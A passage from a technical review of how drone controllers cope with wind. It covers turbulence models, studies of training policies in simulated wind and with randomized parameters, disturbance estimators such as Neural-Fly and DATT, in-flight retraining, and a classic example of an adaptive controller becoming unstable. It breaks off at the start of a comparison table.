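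Aircraft certification standards use a smooth single gust, called the 1-cosine gust:

w(s) = (w_m/2) × [1 − cos(2πs/d)], for s from 0 to d

Here w_m is the peak speed, d is the length of the gust, and s is how far the aircraft has travelled into it. The wind carries the gust past a hovering drone, so a 20 m gust in an 8 m/s wind lasts 2.5 seconds and peaks halfway through.

The Dryden model produces continuous turbulence by filtering random numbers so that successive wind speeds are similar. For the component along the wind, this amounts to

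next u = ρu + σ√(1 − ρ²) × ε, with ρ = exp(−VΔt/L)

where u is the departure from the mean wind, σ is its standard deviation, V is the airspeed, Δt is the time step, L is the typical size of the eddies and ε is a fresh random number from a standard normal distribution. With 10 m eddies, an 8 m/s wind and 30 steps a second, ρ is about 0.97, and a gust fades over roughly 1.25 seconds.

The von Kármán model matches the measured spectrum of turbulence more closely. At spatial frequency Ω, its power along the wind is

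Φ(Ω) = σ² × (2L/π) / [1 + (1.339LΩ)²]^(5/6)

For small eddies, a tenfold increase in frequency cuts the power by a factor of about 46, compared with 100 in the Dryden model, so more of the energy is in fast gusts. A program can generate this kind of wind by adding many sine waves with random phases.

Neither model contains organized structures such as vortices, so an engineer can add them. In a standard model of a vortex, air circles the centre at speed

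v(r) = Γ/(2πr) × [1 − exp(−r²/r_c²)]

where r is the distance from the centre, Γ sets the strength and r_c sets the size of the core. The speed is zero at the centre, peaks just outside the core radius and then falls off roughly as 1/r.

Large-eddy simulation needs the most computation of these options. It solves the equations of airflow on a grid and approximates the eddies that are too small for the grid to represent. Huang used cells about 0.78 m wide to cover a block of air 200 m square and 100 m high. The final run took about 20 hours on 16 processor threads and produced a ten-minute wind record, which the drone simulator replayed from a random starting point in each episode. The cells were still more than three times as wide as the 0.22 m racing drone.

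### Huang's comparison of five training winds

Huang's October 2026 study tested whether a more realistic training wind produces a more robust policy. It compared five levels of realism: no wind, 1-cosine gusts, von Kármán turbulence, turbulence with added vortices and gust fronts, and the large-eddy simulation. Huang trained five policies at each level from different random seeds, then flew each policy for ten episodes in every test wind, giving 50 episodes per combination of training level and test wind. The task was to hover 1 m above the ground. An episode counted as a crash if the drone touched the ground, tilted beyond 60 degrees or left the permitted area.

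The table gives crash rates for the 0.83 kg racing drone at a nominal wind of 8 m/s, except in the no-wind column. The last column gives the total number of crashes.

| Training wind | No wind | Gusts | Turbulence | Vortices | Large-eddy simulation | Crashes in 250 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wind | 6% | 6% | 8% | 6% | 10% | 18 |
| Gusts | 0% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4 |
| Turbulence | 8% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 14% | 22 |
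| Vortices | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| Large-eddy simulation | 4% | 4% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 5 |

Huang concludes that gust training ranks first in every test column, but policies trained with vortices crashed less often in three of the five columns (0% against 2%) and tied in a fourth. Each of those differences is one crash in 50 episodes, well within sampling error, so the data do not show which of the two is better. Tracking error differed by at most 0.04 m between combinations, so it does not distinguish the training winds either.

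The larger gaps are also uncertain. Policies trained on plain turbulence crashed slightly more often than those trained without wind, which would be surprising if confirmed. But each row is based on only five trained policies, and one poor policy could account for most of a row's crashes. The results do support the narrower conclusion that, on this drone, the computationally intensive large-eddy simulation gave no measurable advantage over gusts that take one line of code.

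Several features of the experiment made the type of wind unlikely to matter. The racing drone could cancel the push of an 8 m/s wind by leaning about 3 degrees. The simulator applied the wind force at the centre of mass, so a vortex could push the drone but not rotate it. In the large-eddy simulation, the mean wind was 8 m/s at a height of 10 m, but 5.1 m/s at 1.2 m, close to where the drone hovered.

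Huang gives the range of training winds as 0 to 8 m/s in one place and 0 to 12 m/s in another, so it is also unclear how far the tests went beyond the training range. Learned policies crashed in at most 12% of episodes at 12 m/s, but this is evidence of extrapolation only if the narrower range is correct.

### The conventional controllers in the same tests

The PID controller never crashed in calm air but crashed in every windy episode. Huang attributes these crashes mainly to the gains carried over from the 27 g drone. In the example Huang describes in most detail, the controller lost control about 0.2 seconds after the start, while the drone was still climbing to its hover point. The same early failure occurred at 4 m/s.

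The geometric controller, which never crashed, supports this explanation because Huang tuned its gains on the racing drone in calm air and then left them unchanged. Its tracking error was larger in calm air (0.29 m) than in wind only because calm episodes ended as soon as the drone reached the target, so the initial climb accounted for most of the average.

The conventional controllers seem to have flown fewer episodes than the learned ones. Of the study's 7,290 episodes, 6,750 were for learned policies. That leaves 540, or ten for each conventional controller in each of the 27 test conditions. Even so, the geometric controller flew 270 episodes without crashing, which is strong evidence that it could handle these winds in this simulator.

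### The 27 g drone

Huang repeated the experiment on a model of the 27 g Crazyflie, which is far more sensitive to wind. Huang reports that gust training again ranked first, but in turbulence at 8 m/s, the policies trained without wind had the lowest quoted crash rate (36%) and those trained with vortices had the highest (58%).

An earlier study, *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CrazyFlie 2.X Quadrotor* (2023), also found that a policy trained without disturbances outperformed one trained with random constant pushes when both flew in simulated wind. Neither result shows that wind training is harmful in general. Chance may have contributed to the gap between 36% and 58%, which separates the best and worst of five groups with only five policies each. Still, the two results are a reason to compare against a policy trained without wind instead of assuming that wind training helped.

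Huang concludes that control authority limits robustness more than the realism of the wind does. This fits the tests at 12 m/s, where the wind exceeded the small drone's top speed of 8.3 m/s and every controller failed, but it fits the 8 m/s tests less well. Cancelling the wind's acceleration of about 8 m/s² at that speed requires a lean of about 39 degrees and a thrust of 1.3 times the drone's weight, and the drone can produce 2.25 times its weight. The geometric controller crashed in 0 to 10% of the 8 m/s episodes, on the same drone in the same turbulence. The learned policies therefore crashed in winds that the drone had enough authority to withstand.

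All of these results come from simulated hovering. Huang suggests spending more effort on modelling motors, sensors and delays than on realistic turbulence before flying such a policy on a real racing drone.

### The cost of a wide range

Real race flights at Delft University of Technology measured what happens as the range widens. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, trained policies to fly two racing drones, with 3-inch and 5-inch propellers, around a figure-eight track with seven gates. They measured each drone's parameters and multiplied each one by a random factor between 1 − p and 1 + p in every training episode. They trained policies with p at 0, 10, 20 and 30%, then flew each one three times for 12 seconds. The results for the 5-inch drone were:

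| Randomization | Crash rate in simulation | Gates passed in simulation | Gates passed in real flights | Mean real speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 59–60 | 8–13 | 7.0–7.5 m/s |
| 10% | 1.5% | 58 | 46–47 | 8.6–8.7 m/s |
| 20% | 0.3% | 58 | 48–49 | 8.1–8.2 m/s |
| 30% | 0.1% | 48 | 41–42 | 7.0 m/s |

The policy trained without randomization was the fastest in simulation but failed on the real drone. A randomization range of 10% was enough to fix this, while 30% reduced the speed by about a fifth. The 3-inch drone also failed without randomization and passed 35 to 39 gates at the other settings. The best range was therefore wide enough to include the real drone's modelling errors but not much wider. These flights were indoors, so the result concerns errors in the drone's parameters and may not apply to wind.

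The training reward also explains why the fastest simulated policy crashed more. A collision carried a 10-point penalty and ended the episode, while a full run with the 5-inch drone earned nearly 100 points. On average, the policy lost few points to occasional crashes compared with what it gained by flying faster.

Ferede and colleagues trained another policy on much wider randomization ranges that covered both drones. It flew both, whereas policies trained for one drone crashed in at least 99.8% of simulated episodes on the other. It passed 31 gates on the 3-inch drone, fewer than the specialized policies, and 46 on the 5-inch drone, more than the specialized policy with 30% randomization.

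This may be because of how the parameters varied together. The 30% setting varied the strength of each rotor's effect on pitch separately, which produced many lopsided drones. The general policy's program drew one strength for the whole drone and then varied the rotors only slightly around it. A large range of plausible drones may be easier to learn than a smaller range that includes many implausible ones.

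*Sim-to-(Multi)-Real* (Molchanov, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found a similar trade-off in slower flight. A policy trained for a 33 g Crazyflie also flew a 124 g drone, with an average tracking error of 0.47 m. Randomizing the parameters by 20% during training reduced this error to 0.33 m and barely changed the Crazyflie's, which rose from 0.19 m to 0.20 m. Drawing the parameters from broad limits that covered many kinds of drone gave errors of 0.35 m on the heavier drone and 0.25 m on the Crazyflie.

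Randomizing the starting state can also help. Molchanov and colleagues began each training episode in a random orientation, with random spin and speeds of up to 1 m/s. The resulting policy, trained without parameter randomization, recovered from 80% of throws of the real Crazyflie, often at more than 3 m/s.

Training may fail altogether if the disturbances are too strong. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) reports that four existing learning methods produced no reasonable policy for a simulated Crazyflie when training included severe random disturbances. The paper proposes a competing method, so its authors had less reason to tune the other four.

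### Who knows the right distribution?

Recht (2026), in *Reticulating Splines*, doubts that anyone can justify a particular choice of distribution. He asks what it would mean to sample a surface's coefficient of friction, and which distribution of coefficients would be correct. The same problem applies to wind. A weather record can show how wind speeds are distributed at an airfield, but not the distribution of gusts behind the building where the drone will fly next year.

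A more realistic simulator doesn't settle which disturbances to train on. In an earlier post, Recht asks how anyone could validate a claim that a simulator is high-fidelity, since components that behave very differently can look the same inside a feedback loop. *Reticulating Splines* adds the reverse case, in which two nearly identical systems behave very differently once a controller is connected. The model has to be accurate about the behavior that matters to the controller, and Recht argues that an engineer usually can't know in advance which behavior that is.

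Measurements from normal operation may not identify the parameters either. Suppose a robot follows next x = 1.1x + u while its controller applies u = −0.6x. The recorded data follow next x = 0.5x. A robot that follows next x = 0.8x + 0.5u would produce the same data under that controller. If the engineer raised the gain from 0.6 to 2.2, the first robot would diverge and the second would settle. Adding random commands to the controller's own would distinguish the two robots, but this carries some risk on an expensive robot.

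Recht also warns against testing errors one at a time, because a system can tolerate each error separately and still become unstable when several occur together. Domain randomization varies many parameters at once, but it rarely draws extreme combinations. If it draws ten parameters independently and uniformly, all ten fall in the worst tenth of their ranges once in ten billion draws on average.

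### Training for the worst case

The alternative is to search for the conditions in which the policy does worst and train more on those. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, compare the two approaches for linear systems:

average case: choose K to minimize the average of C(K, θ)

worst case: choose K to minimize the largest value of C(K, θ) − C(K*(θ), θ)

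K*(θ) is the best controller for a system with parameters θ, so the second objective minimizes the largest shortfall from the best achievable performance. Control engineers have worked on such methods, known as robust control, for decades. Recht attributes the methods' unpopularity to the conservative policies they produce, which give up performance in ordinary conditions to guard against rare ones.

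Fujinami and colleagues also partly answer the question of which distribution to use. They estimate the parameters from N experiments with random commands, calculate a region that very probably contains the true values, and sample uniformly from that region. The region's width falls roughly as 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of experiments roughly halves it. They prove that the extra cost of the resulting controller then falls in proportion to 1/N, the fastest rate any method can achieve.

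The bound for the worst-case controller also falls as 1/N, but it can be larger by a factor of up to the number of unknown parameters. With few experiments, the worst-case controller can perform better because it can stabilize the system from a rough estimate. This suggests using worst-case training when data are scarce and averaging over a measured range when data are plentiful.

The theory applies to a linear system with fixed unknown parameters. A drone's mass and motor response fit that description reasonably well, and more flights will narrow the range of values they could have. Wind does not fit it, because wind changes from day to day and place to place. More measurements give a better estimate of how wind varies, but its range stays wide.

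### The reply from practice

Engineers often choose a plausible distribution of disturbances, deploy the policy, add whatever went wrong to the simulator and train again. Recht describes this cycle with some irony but concedes that "it's been great working so far".

Real flights partly support that reply. Habel, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *GustPilot*, measured the wind from their fans and chose training ranges that slightly exceeded it. They modelled each fan as a jet that widens and slows with distance, and left the wind off in about half of the episodes. They trained the policy with one fan and one gate. It then guided a real 50 g drone through six gates in the wind of four fans, and completed all ten flights.

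That success also depended on the controller that carried out the policy's velocity commands. It measured the drone's acceleration and quickly corrected any deviation from the target. When Habel and colleagues replaced it with a standard PID controller and kept the same training procedure, the drone completed nine of ten flights in calm air and none with the four fans.

Deploying a controller and correcting it after it fails is practical for a 50 g drone in a laboratory, where a crash does little damage. If a heavier drone is flying over people, even the first failure may do too much harm for this approach to be acceptable, which makes the worst-case approach more attractive despite its lower performance.

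## Estimating the disturbance and adapting during operation

A force that was absent from training still affects the drone's attitude, acceleration and motor commands, and a controller can use these signals to adapt in flight. Designs differ in how much they change. Some update only an estimate of the wind or force, which a fixed policy takes as an input. Others adjust a few coefficients in a learned model, and those that change the most retrain the model or the policy while the drone flies.

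### A fixed policy with a wind estimate

Tasim and Sun's July 2026 controller adds a learned correction of up to 10 N of thrust and 5 N·m of torque about each axis to the output of a PD controller. The policy that computes the correction receives the estimated wind, the drone's motion, its tracking error and its own previous correction. Neither the estimator nor the policy changes in flight, so the controller adapts only by updating its wind estimate.

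Each of 225 simulated flights with the learned correction was paired with a flight of the PD controller alone in the same wind, turbulence and sensor noise. The learned correction gave the lower horizontal error in every pair and cut the average RMSE by 48%. In 144 pairs of climbing flights, it cut the horizontal error from 0.73 m to 0.44 m. The table shows the level flights, including a third set in which the policy received zeros instead of the wind estimate.

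| Mean wind at 10 m height | PD controller alone | Correction, wind inputs set to zero | Correction with wind estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 0.65 m | 0.56 m | 0.51 m |
| 6 m/s | 0.75 m | 0.66 m | 0.53 m |
| 8 m/s | 0.96 m | 0.84 m | 0.59 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.48 m | 1.18 m | 0.76 m |
| 12 m/s | 2.74 m | 1.68 m | 1.03 m |
| All | 1.32 m | 0.99 m | 0.68 m |

Part of the PD controller's error is a steady offset, which an integral term would remove. This term helps less when the aircraft flies a route, because the relative wind changes at every turn, but these flights do not show how much less.

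Tasim and Sun credit the wind estimate with nearly half of the improvement, based on the column with zeroed inputs. For that column, they used the same network with the wind estimate set to zero instead of training another network without wind information. The zeros falsely indicate still air, a condition absent from training, where the wind was always at least 3 m/s. A policy trained without the estimate might have learned to infer the wind from the drone's tilt and tracking error. Their figure therefore probably overstates what an estimator would add to a good policy without one.

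Tasim and Sun calculated the estimator's error of 0.40 m/s by averaging the estimate over a whole flight before comparing it with the true mean wind, but the policy needs an estimate at every step. Over individual six-second windows, the error was 1.05 m/s. The policy receives an estimate smoothed over about three seconds, and its error is probably between these two values. The estimator's inputs also include averages over the past 10 and 30 seconds, which suit a slowly changing mean wind better than gusts. In the lightest winds of the climbing flights, using the estimate slightly increased the horizontal error, from 0.398 m to 0.409 m.

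### Winds of 13 to 15 m/s

Tasim and Sun trained the policy on mean winds of 3 to 12 m/s and also flew it in winds of 13, 14 and 15 m/s. Over 90 flights, the policy's average error was 1.30 m, 74.9% lower than the PD controller's 5.19 m. The error on its worst flight was 3.8 m, compared with 47 m for the PD controller.

Tasim and Sun point out that most of that reduction reflects how badly the baseline PD controller performed. Its error exceeded 15 m in five of the 90 flights, which raised its average far above its median. The learned controller's error also grew, from 1.03 m at 12 m/s to 1.30 m.

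The two controllers may also have had different lean limits. Flying upwind at 8 m/s in a 20 m/s wind brings the PD controller to its 35-degree limit. The learned correction adds torque after that limit is applied, so it may tilt the drone further. If so, some of its advantage comes from the extra lean, which a controller could use without estimating the wind. A PD baseline with a higher limit would test this.

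The simulator also caps the mean wind at 20 m/s. The nominal speeds are for a height of 10 m, and wind strengthens with height. In one example flight at a nominal 6 m/s, the wind at the drone was about 9.6 m/s. At that ratio, a nominal 12 m/s becomes 19.2 m/s at the drone, and every nominal speed above 12.5 m/s hits the cap. The tests may therefore have gone only slightly beyond the training winds. However, the gap between the controllers kept growing from 13 to 15 m/s, so the cap did not make the three settings identical. The results are good evidence that the policy stays stable just past its training range, but they provide little evidence about how it behaves in much stronger winds.

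### Estimating the force instead of the wind

A controller can also estimate the disturbance force directly, without working out which wind caused it. *DATT* (Huang, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy that receives the true disturbance force in simulation. On the real drone, the policy instead receives an estimate of the force from L1 adaptive control, a family of methods that update an estimate very quickly and then smooth it with a low-pass filter.

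At each step, the estimator predicts the drone's velocity from gravity, thrust and the current force estimate. For a short time step Δt, its new estimate of the disturbance acceleration is roughly

(measured velocity − predicted velocity) / Δt

An unexpected push of 2 m/s² adds 0.04 m/s to the velocity over a 0.02 s time step, and dividing by the time step recovers the 2 m/s². The same division amplifies sensor noise, so the filter is necessary. A stronger filter removes more noise but delays the estimate.

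A 40 g drone flew in front of three fans, with a soft cardboard plate hanging below it to catch the wind. On smooth paths, the average error was 0.095 m with the disturbance estimate and 0.118 m with the estimate held at zero. On zigzag paths too sharp for any drone to follow exactly, the policy had an error of 0.161 m with the estimate and crashed without it.

Huang and colleagues also tried a neural network as the estimator. It was slightly better than the L1 estimator in simulation, with an error of 0.055 m against 0.062 m. On the real drone it was worse, at 0.115 m on smooth paths and 0.193 m on zigzags, although the results varied a lot between flights. They suggest that the real drone's measurements and commands differed from those in the network's training data. A disturbance can take a learned estimator outside its own training conditions just when the policy most depends on its estimates.

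Replacing the learned estimator does not remove the policy's own limits. Pan and colleagues retrained DATT with disturbances of up to 1 m/s² along each axis and tested it in simulation. With a disturbance of 0.5 m/s² per axis, the drone hovered 0.009 m from the target. At 2 m/s² per axis, it hovered 0.231 m away and crashed when following a circle or a figure-eight. A conventional predictive controller with the same type of estimator completed both paths, so the crashes probably came from the policy's response to disturbances larger than those in its training.

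### Using the estimate to choose a route

Tang and colleagues use a force estimate in two ways. They subtract the estimated disturbance from the acceleration that the policy requests, which cancels much of the wind's push. They also give the estimate to the policy, which steers the drone between obstacles. During training, they penalize the policy when an obstacle is too close on the drone's downwind side.

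Across 12 simulated wind settings, giving the policy the disturbance estimate raised the success rate by an average of 8.3 percentage points over cancellation alone. The clearest evidence comes from one obstacle layout, tested with a 7.5 m/s crosswind from each side. The full method succeeded in all 20 flights in each wind direction and passed the central obstacles on a different side for each direction. Cancellation alone succeeded in 12 of 20 flights in one direction and none in the other.

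In real flights among obstacles and fans, the full method succeeded in 18 of 20 trials and cancellation alone in 13, a difference that could be due to chance. Before these flights, Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned the estimator, already trained on simulated data, on about ten minutes of manually piloted flight.

### Estimating torque as well as force

A load on one arm twists a drone as well as pulling it down. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (Saj, Vemuri and colleagues, May 2026) describes a controller that estimates three components of force and three of torque. Its recurrent network uses 1.3 seconds of measurements, including the signals sent to each motor. The policy then commands total thrust and rotation rates, which a conventional controller on the drone carries out.

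On a 31.5 g drone, a central payload of 25% of the drone's mass raised the hover error from 0.024 m to 0.030 m for the policy given a disturbance estimate. For a policy trained without disturbances, the error rose from 0.074 m to 0.160 m. A third policy, trained with random forces and torques but given no estimate, oscillated even without a payload, and Saj and colleagues judged it unsafe to fly with one.

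Saj and colleagues conclude that adaptation works better than domain randomization alone. But Habel and colleagues' policy, which guided a drone through the wind of four fans, shows that randomized training does not always cause such oscillations. Saj and colleagues also used three short flights to correct the estimator's constant errors, and added a term that accumulates the height error. This term is a form of integral control and could by itself remove much of the sag under a steady load. They tested with fixed and swinging payloads, so the results do not show how well the estimator tracks wind.

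### Neural-Fly: a learned force model with adjustable coefficients

A force estimator tells the controller what is pushing the drone now. It cannot tell how the force will change as the drone turns. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, addressed this by learning how the force depends on the drone's motion and leaving only a few numbers to adjust in flight. Their model is

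force ≈ φ(x) × a

Here x contains the drone's velocity, attitude and motor commands, φ is a neural network that stays fixed in flight, and a is a list of coefficients that depend on the wind.

The drag law shows why such a split is possible. For a drone moving at speed v with a stronger wind w along the same line, drag is proportional to

(v − w)² = v² − 2w × v + w²

The functions v², v and 1 are the same in every wind. The wind affects only their coefficients, which are 1, −2w and w². Once the controller has found the coefficients, it can calculate the new drag as soon as the drone changes speed. Real aerodynamics is more complicated, so Neural-Fly learns its functions from data. Its network produces four functions, and each of the three force components has its own four coefficients, so the controller adjusts 12 numbers.

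The training data came from a 2.6 kg drone that flew random paths in a wind tunnel for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from 0 to 6.1 m/s. For each moment of flight, the researchers calculated the force that the standard equations did not account for. Each training step uses two batches of data from one wind. The program finds the coefficients that best fit the first batch, then adjusts the network so that the same coefficients also predict the forces in the second.

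### Keeping the wind's identity out of the network

In the training data, a drone's attitude indicates which wind it was flying in, so the network could learn a separate force pattern for each lean angle and leave the coefficients almost unchanged. That would fit the data but fail when the drone leaned for another reason. For example, if the drone leaned to accelerate in light wind, the network would predict the force of a strong wind.

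To prevent this, O'Connell and colleagues trained a second network, h, to guess which of the six winds produced each output of φ. They then trained φ to minimize

(force prediction error)² − 0.1 × (error of h's guess)

The second term penalizes φ for outputs that reveal the wind, so information about the wind has to go into the coefficients. On paths unlike those in the training data, this penalty reduced overfitting and gave a lower prediction error late in training. The reported flight comparisons do not include a network trained without the penalty, so its effect on tracking error is unknown.

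They also used spectral normalization, as in Neural-Lander, to limit the network's slope. The network's inputs include the motor commands, and its predicted force changes the next motor commands, so a steep slope could amplify small changes on each pass through this loop.

### Adjusting the coefficients in flight

The controller combines the position and velocity errors into one number per axis:

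s = velocity error + Λ × position error

It then commands the force

u = force for the planned motion − K × s − φâ

where Λ and K are gains and â is the current estimate of the coefficients. For a single coefficient, the update is

rate of change of â = −λâ − (P/R) × φ × (φâ − y) + P × φ × s

The second term on the right uses the prediction error to move â towards the value that would have predicted y, the force calculated from the measured acceleration. R is larger when the measurements are noisier, which slows this correction.

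The last term uses the tracking error. If the drone stays off its path, s keeps its sign and â keeps changing, so this term acts as an integral term. The first term pulls â back towards zero at rate λ, which limits drift when the flight data are insufficient to determine the coefficients. P, which has its own update equation, measures the uncertainty in â, so the controller adjusts uncertain coefficients faster.

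All this took about 10 ms per step on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer that ran the position controller 50 times a second. The drone's standard autopilot controlled its attitude.

### Neural-Fly in the wind tunnel

The drone flew six laps of a figure-eight 2.5 m wide and 1.5 m tall in each wind condition. The table gives the average position error in centimetres. Incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI) calculates the unexplained force from the measured acceleration and cancels it at the next step.

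| Controller | 0 m/s | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1–10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear controller with integral term | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 adaptive control | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly's update without the learned network | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly with a network from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
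| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

O'Connell and colleagues report that Neural-Fly reduced error by an average of 66% relative to the nonlinear controller, 42% relative to L1 and 35% relative to INDI. The nonlinear controller is conventional but has an integral term, so the first comparison helps answer the question that Tasim and Sun's baseline left open. Its error was still more than twice Neural-Fly's in every wind. O'Connell and colleagues note that in a steady hover the integral term would eventually remove the error too. Learning has the advantage when forces change as the drone moves.

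Neural-Fly's advantage over INDI was smallest in the strongest wind. Its error was 54% lower than INDI's in still air but only 14% lower at 12.1 m/s, about twice the highest training wind. It still worked that far outside its training range, but the learned network added little over INDI, which needs no training data.

INDI might also have done better on other hardware. O'Connell and colleagues ran every controller at 50 steps a second, while earlier INDI work used 500 steps a second and direct motor-speed sensors. The comparison is fair for a standard drone with a slow outer controller, but it does not show which method is best on a custom racing drone.

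The tunnel flights relied on external cameras for position. Outdoors, with satellite positioning and wind of up to 4.9 m/s, the average error was 7.5 cm.

### What the stability proof assumes

O'Connell and colleagues proved that the position error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than

C₁ × (model error) + C₂ × (measurement noise) + C₃ × (λ × size of a + rate of change of a)

where each quantity takes its largest value over the flight and the three constants depend on the controller. The proof covers changing winds and does not require the flight path to reveal every coefficient.

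The proof assumes that the planned path is smooth and that the model error, the noise and the rate at which the wind changes are all bounded. As with Neural-Lander, the training data alone is not enough to determine the largest model error in a new wind. A strong, sudden gust makes the rate of wind change large, so the proof then allows a large error.

The equations also assume that the drone produces the commanded force exactly and instantly. A real drone has to tilt first, and its rotors have a maximum thrust. Computation and communication alone delayed the commands by 15 to 30 ms. The proof therefore does not cover a drone near its limits, and O'Connell and colleagues call for more research on that case.

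Designs since Neural-Fly (2022) have often put the adaptable part inside a learned policy. DATT gives its policy a force estimate. In *A Learning-based Quadcopter Controller with Extreme Adaptation*, Zhang, Loquercio and colleagues (2024) trained a policy that sets motor speeds and receives eight numbers inferred from recent measurements and commands. The same policy flew two drones that differed by a factor of 3.7 in mass and more than 100 in propeller constants. These later designs cope with a wider range of vehicles, but they lack a comparable proof for the whole controller.

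### Retraining the policy in flight

Pan and colleagues change the whole policy. Their system keeps a record of the last two seconds of flight when the drone hovers, or the last five when it follows a path. Every three seconds, it trains three small networks on this record to predict the acceleration that the simple equations miss. It adds their average prediction to the training simulator. Every five seconds, it retrains the policy in the corrected simulator and sends the new version to the drone.

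Training in the corrected simulator removes the steady offset without giving the policy a memory. A level drone at the target drifts away in this simulator, so training rewards commands that tilt it into the wind, and the policy's weights come to encode that correction.

Retraining is fast because the simulator is differentiable, meaning the program can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the reward. Each policy update takes about 1.5 seconds on a powerful desktop graphics processor. The reported five seconds of training is based on three updates, which usually gave most of the improvement. In flight, three updates take about 15 seconds because the system starts one only every five seconds.

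With the push of 2 m/s² along each axis, retraining reduced the hover error from 1.228 m to 0.105 m, compared with 0.231 m for DATT and 0.552 m for the predictive controller with an L1 estimator. The retrained policy also followed the circle and the figure-eight on which DATT crashed. But in the familiar condition of no disturbance, its error on the circle was 0.167 m, against DATT's 0.058 m.

When the researchers reversed a weaker push every 15 seconds, the policy adjusted within two updates each time. A 2.5-second gust would usually end before an update could help, and the next policy might then compensate for wind that had already stopped. The method suits changes that persist, such as a new payload or a steady wind. In real tests, a 190 g drone flying in front of a fan with an extra 70 g on board adapted in two or three updates.

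The drone also has to stay in the air until the first update arrives, and the old policy determines which data the system collects until then. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that noise or bias in the learned correction can slow or spoil the adaptation.

### FALCON's nine minutes of learning

*FALCON* (Lale, Renn and colleagues, 2024) addresses quickly changing turbulence with a system that learns to predict it. Caltech reports that the researchers tested the system on a wing with pressure sensors and movable control surfaces, placed in a wind tunnel behind a large cylinder that made the airflow irregular. After about nine minutes of learning, the system could stabilize the wing.

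FALCON represents the changing airflow as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Most of the energy in turbulence is at low frequencies, so fairly few waves can describe it. Anima Anandkumar, one of the researchers, said in Tech Briefs' *AI Helps UAVs Predict Oncoming Turbulence* that reinforcement learning without such a model needs much more data.

Learning a model on the physical wing took nine minutes, while Pan and colleagues took a few seconds to adjust a policy that already worked. The wing could also make mistakes while learning without crashing, because it was on a fixed mount. The wing experiment shows that a system can learn to counter violent turbulence from a modest amount of real data, but a free-flying drone would need another controller to keep it in the air while it learned.

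### How adaptation can make a stable system unstable

An adaptive controller changes its own feedback, so it can move from a safe setting to an unsafe one. Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein (1985) gave the best-known example in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. Their system has an output y and a command u, and the engineer believes that it follows

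y′ = −y + 2u

where y′ is the rate of change of y. The aim is to make y behave like a reference ym, which follows a target r:

ym′ = −3ym + 3r

The controller is u = k_r × r − k × y. If the engineer's model were right, k = 1 and k_r = 1.5 would give exactly the desired behaviour. The controller does not know these values, so it adjusts both gains using the error e = y − ym:

k′ = γ × e × y and k_r′ = −γ × e × r

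Here γ sets the speed of adaptation. For the engineer's model, theory guarantees that the error goes to zero. But the real system has an actuator that takes time to respond, so y follows v instead of u:

y′ = −y + 2v, with v″ + 30v′ + 229v = 229u

The actuator passes slow commands almost unchanged, but at 16.1 radians a second the whole system lags by half a cycle, so corrections arrive with the wrong sign. This is harmless at a low gain. With fixed gains, the system is stable for any k from −0.5 to 17, and the ideal value is 1.

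Now suppose the target is a constant 2 and the measured output carries a ripple of 0.5 sin(16.1t), perhaps from vibration. The ripple appears in both e and y, so their product contains the ripple's square, which is never negative and pushes k upward on average. A higher k would lower the output, but the other update raises k_r to compensate. Any pair with k_r = k + 0.5 holds a constant output on target, so the tracking error does little to stop the drift.

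When the equations are averaged over each ripple, with γ = 1, k rises from 1 to only about 7.5 in the first minute. The ripple grows as k rises, which speeds up the drift, and k passes 17 about 15 seconds later. The output then oscillates with growing amplitude. A short test would have ended before this, with the average output close to the target.

On a drone, the slow actuator corresponds to the time the motors and body take to respond, and the ripple corresponds to vibration or sensor noise. The example shows that a proof for a simplified model can leave out the part of the system that causes the failure, though it is not evidence that adaptive drones usually fail this way.

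### How later designs limit the drift

One remedy is to vary the target so that the measurements determine both gains, which control engineers call persistent excitation. O'Connell and colleagues point out a drawback for drones, which would have to leave their intended path to gather the information.

Another remedy is leakage, which steadily pulls the gains back towards zero. In the example above, a leak of 5% a second would hold k at about 1.2, but the output would settle about 2% below the target. A leak of 2% a second would be too weak to stop the runaway. The term −λâ in Neural-Fly is a leak of this kind, and it contributes the λ × size of a term in the error limit. Bøhn and colleagues' integral decayed by 1% a step, which similarly limited its growth but left part of the offset in place.

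Neural-Fly also learns from its prediction error, which gives information about the force even when the drone is on its path. Its compact model leaves fewer directions in which the coefficients can drift. Neither feature removes the delay that the proof leaves out, so engineers must still choose adaptation gains that the real drone can tolerate.

L1 adaptive control filters its correction so that it acts mainly at frequencies where the system responds promptly. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that high adaptation gains can still make the controller sensitive to unmodelled dynamics, and other work finding that, under some conditions, it behaves much like an ordinary proportional-integral controller. This similarity may limit how much it adapts, but also makes its behaviour easier to analyse.

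Fixed networks still have part of this problem. In Tasim and Sun's controller, the wind estimate changes the motor commands, which are inputs to the estimator, so an error in one estimate can carry into the next. However, no gain can drift without limit as in the Rohrs example. Retraining creates a slower loop, in which each policy determines the data used to train the next. Pan and colleagues' policy stayed stable throughout their test with a reversing push, but they do not prove that it always will.

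### Choosing between the methods

The right method depends first on how long the disturbance lasts compared with the time the controller takes to adapt.

| What changes in flight | Speed | Data needed | Guarantee | Outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
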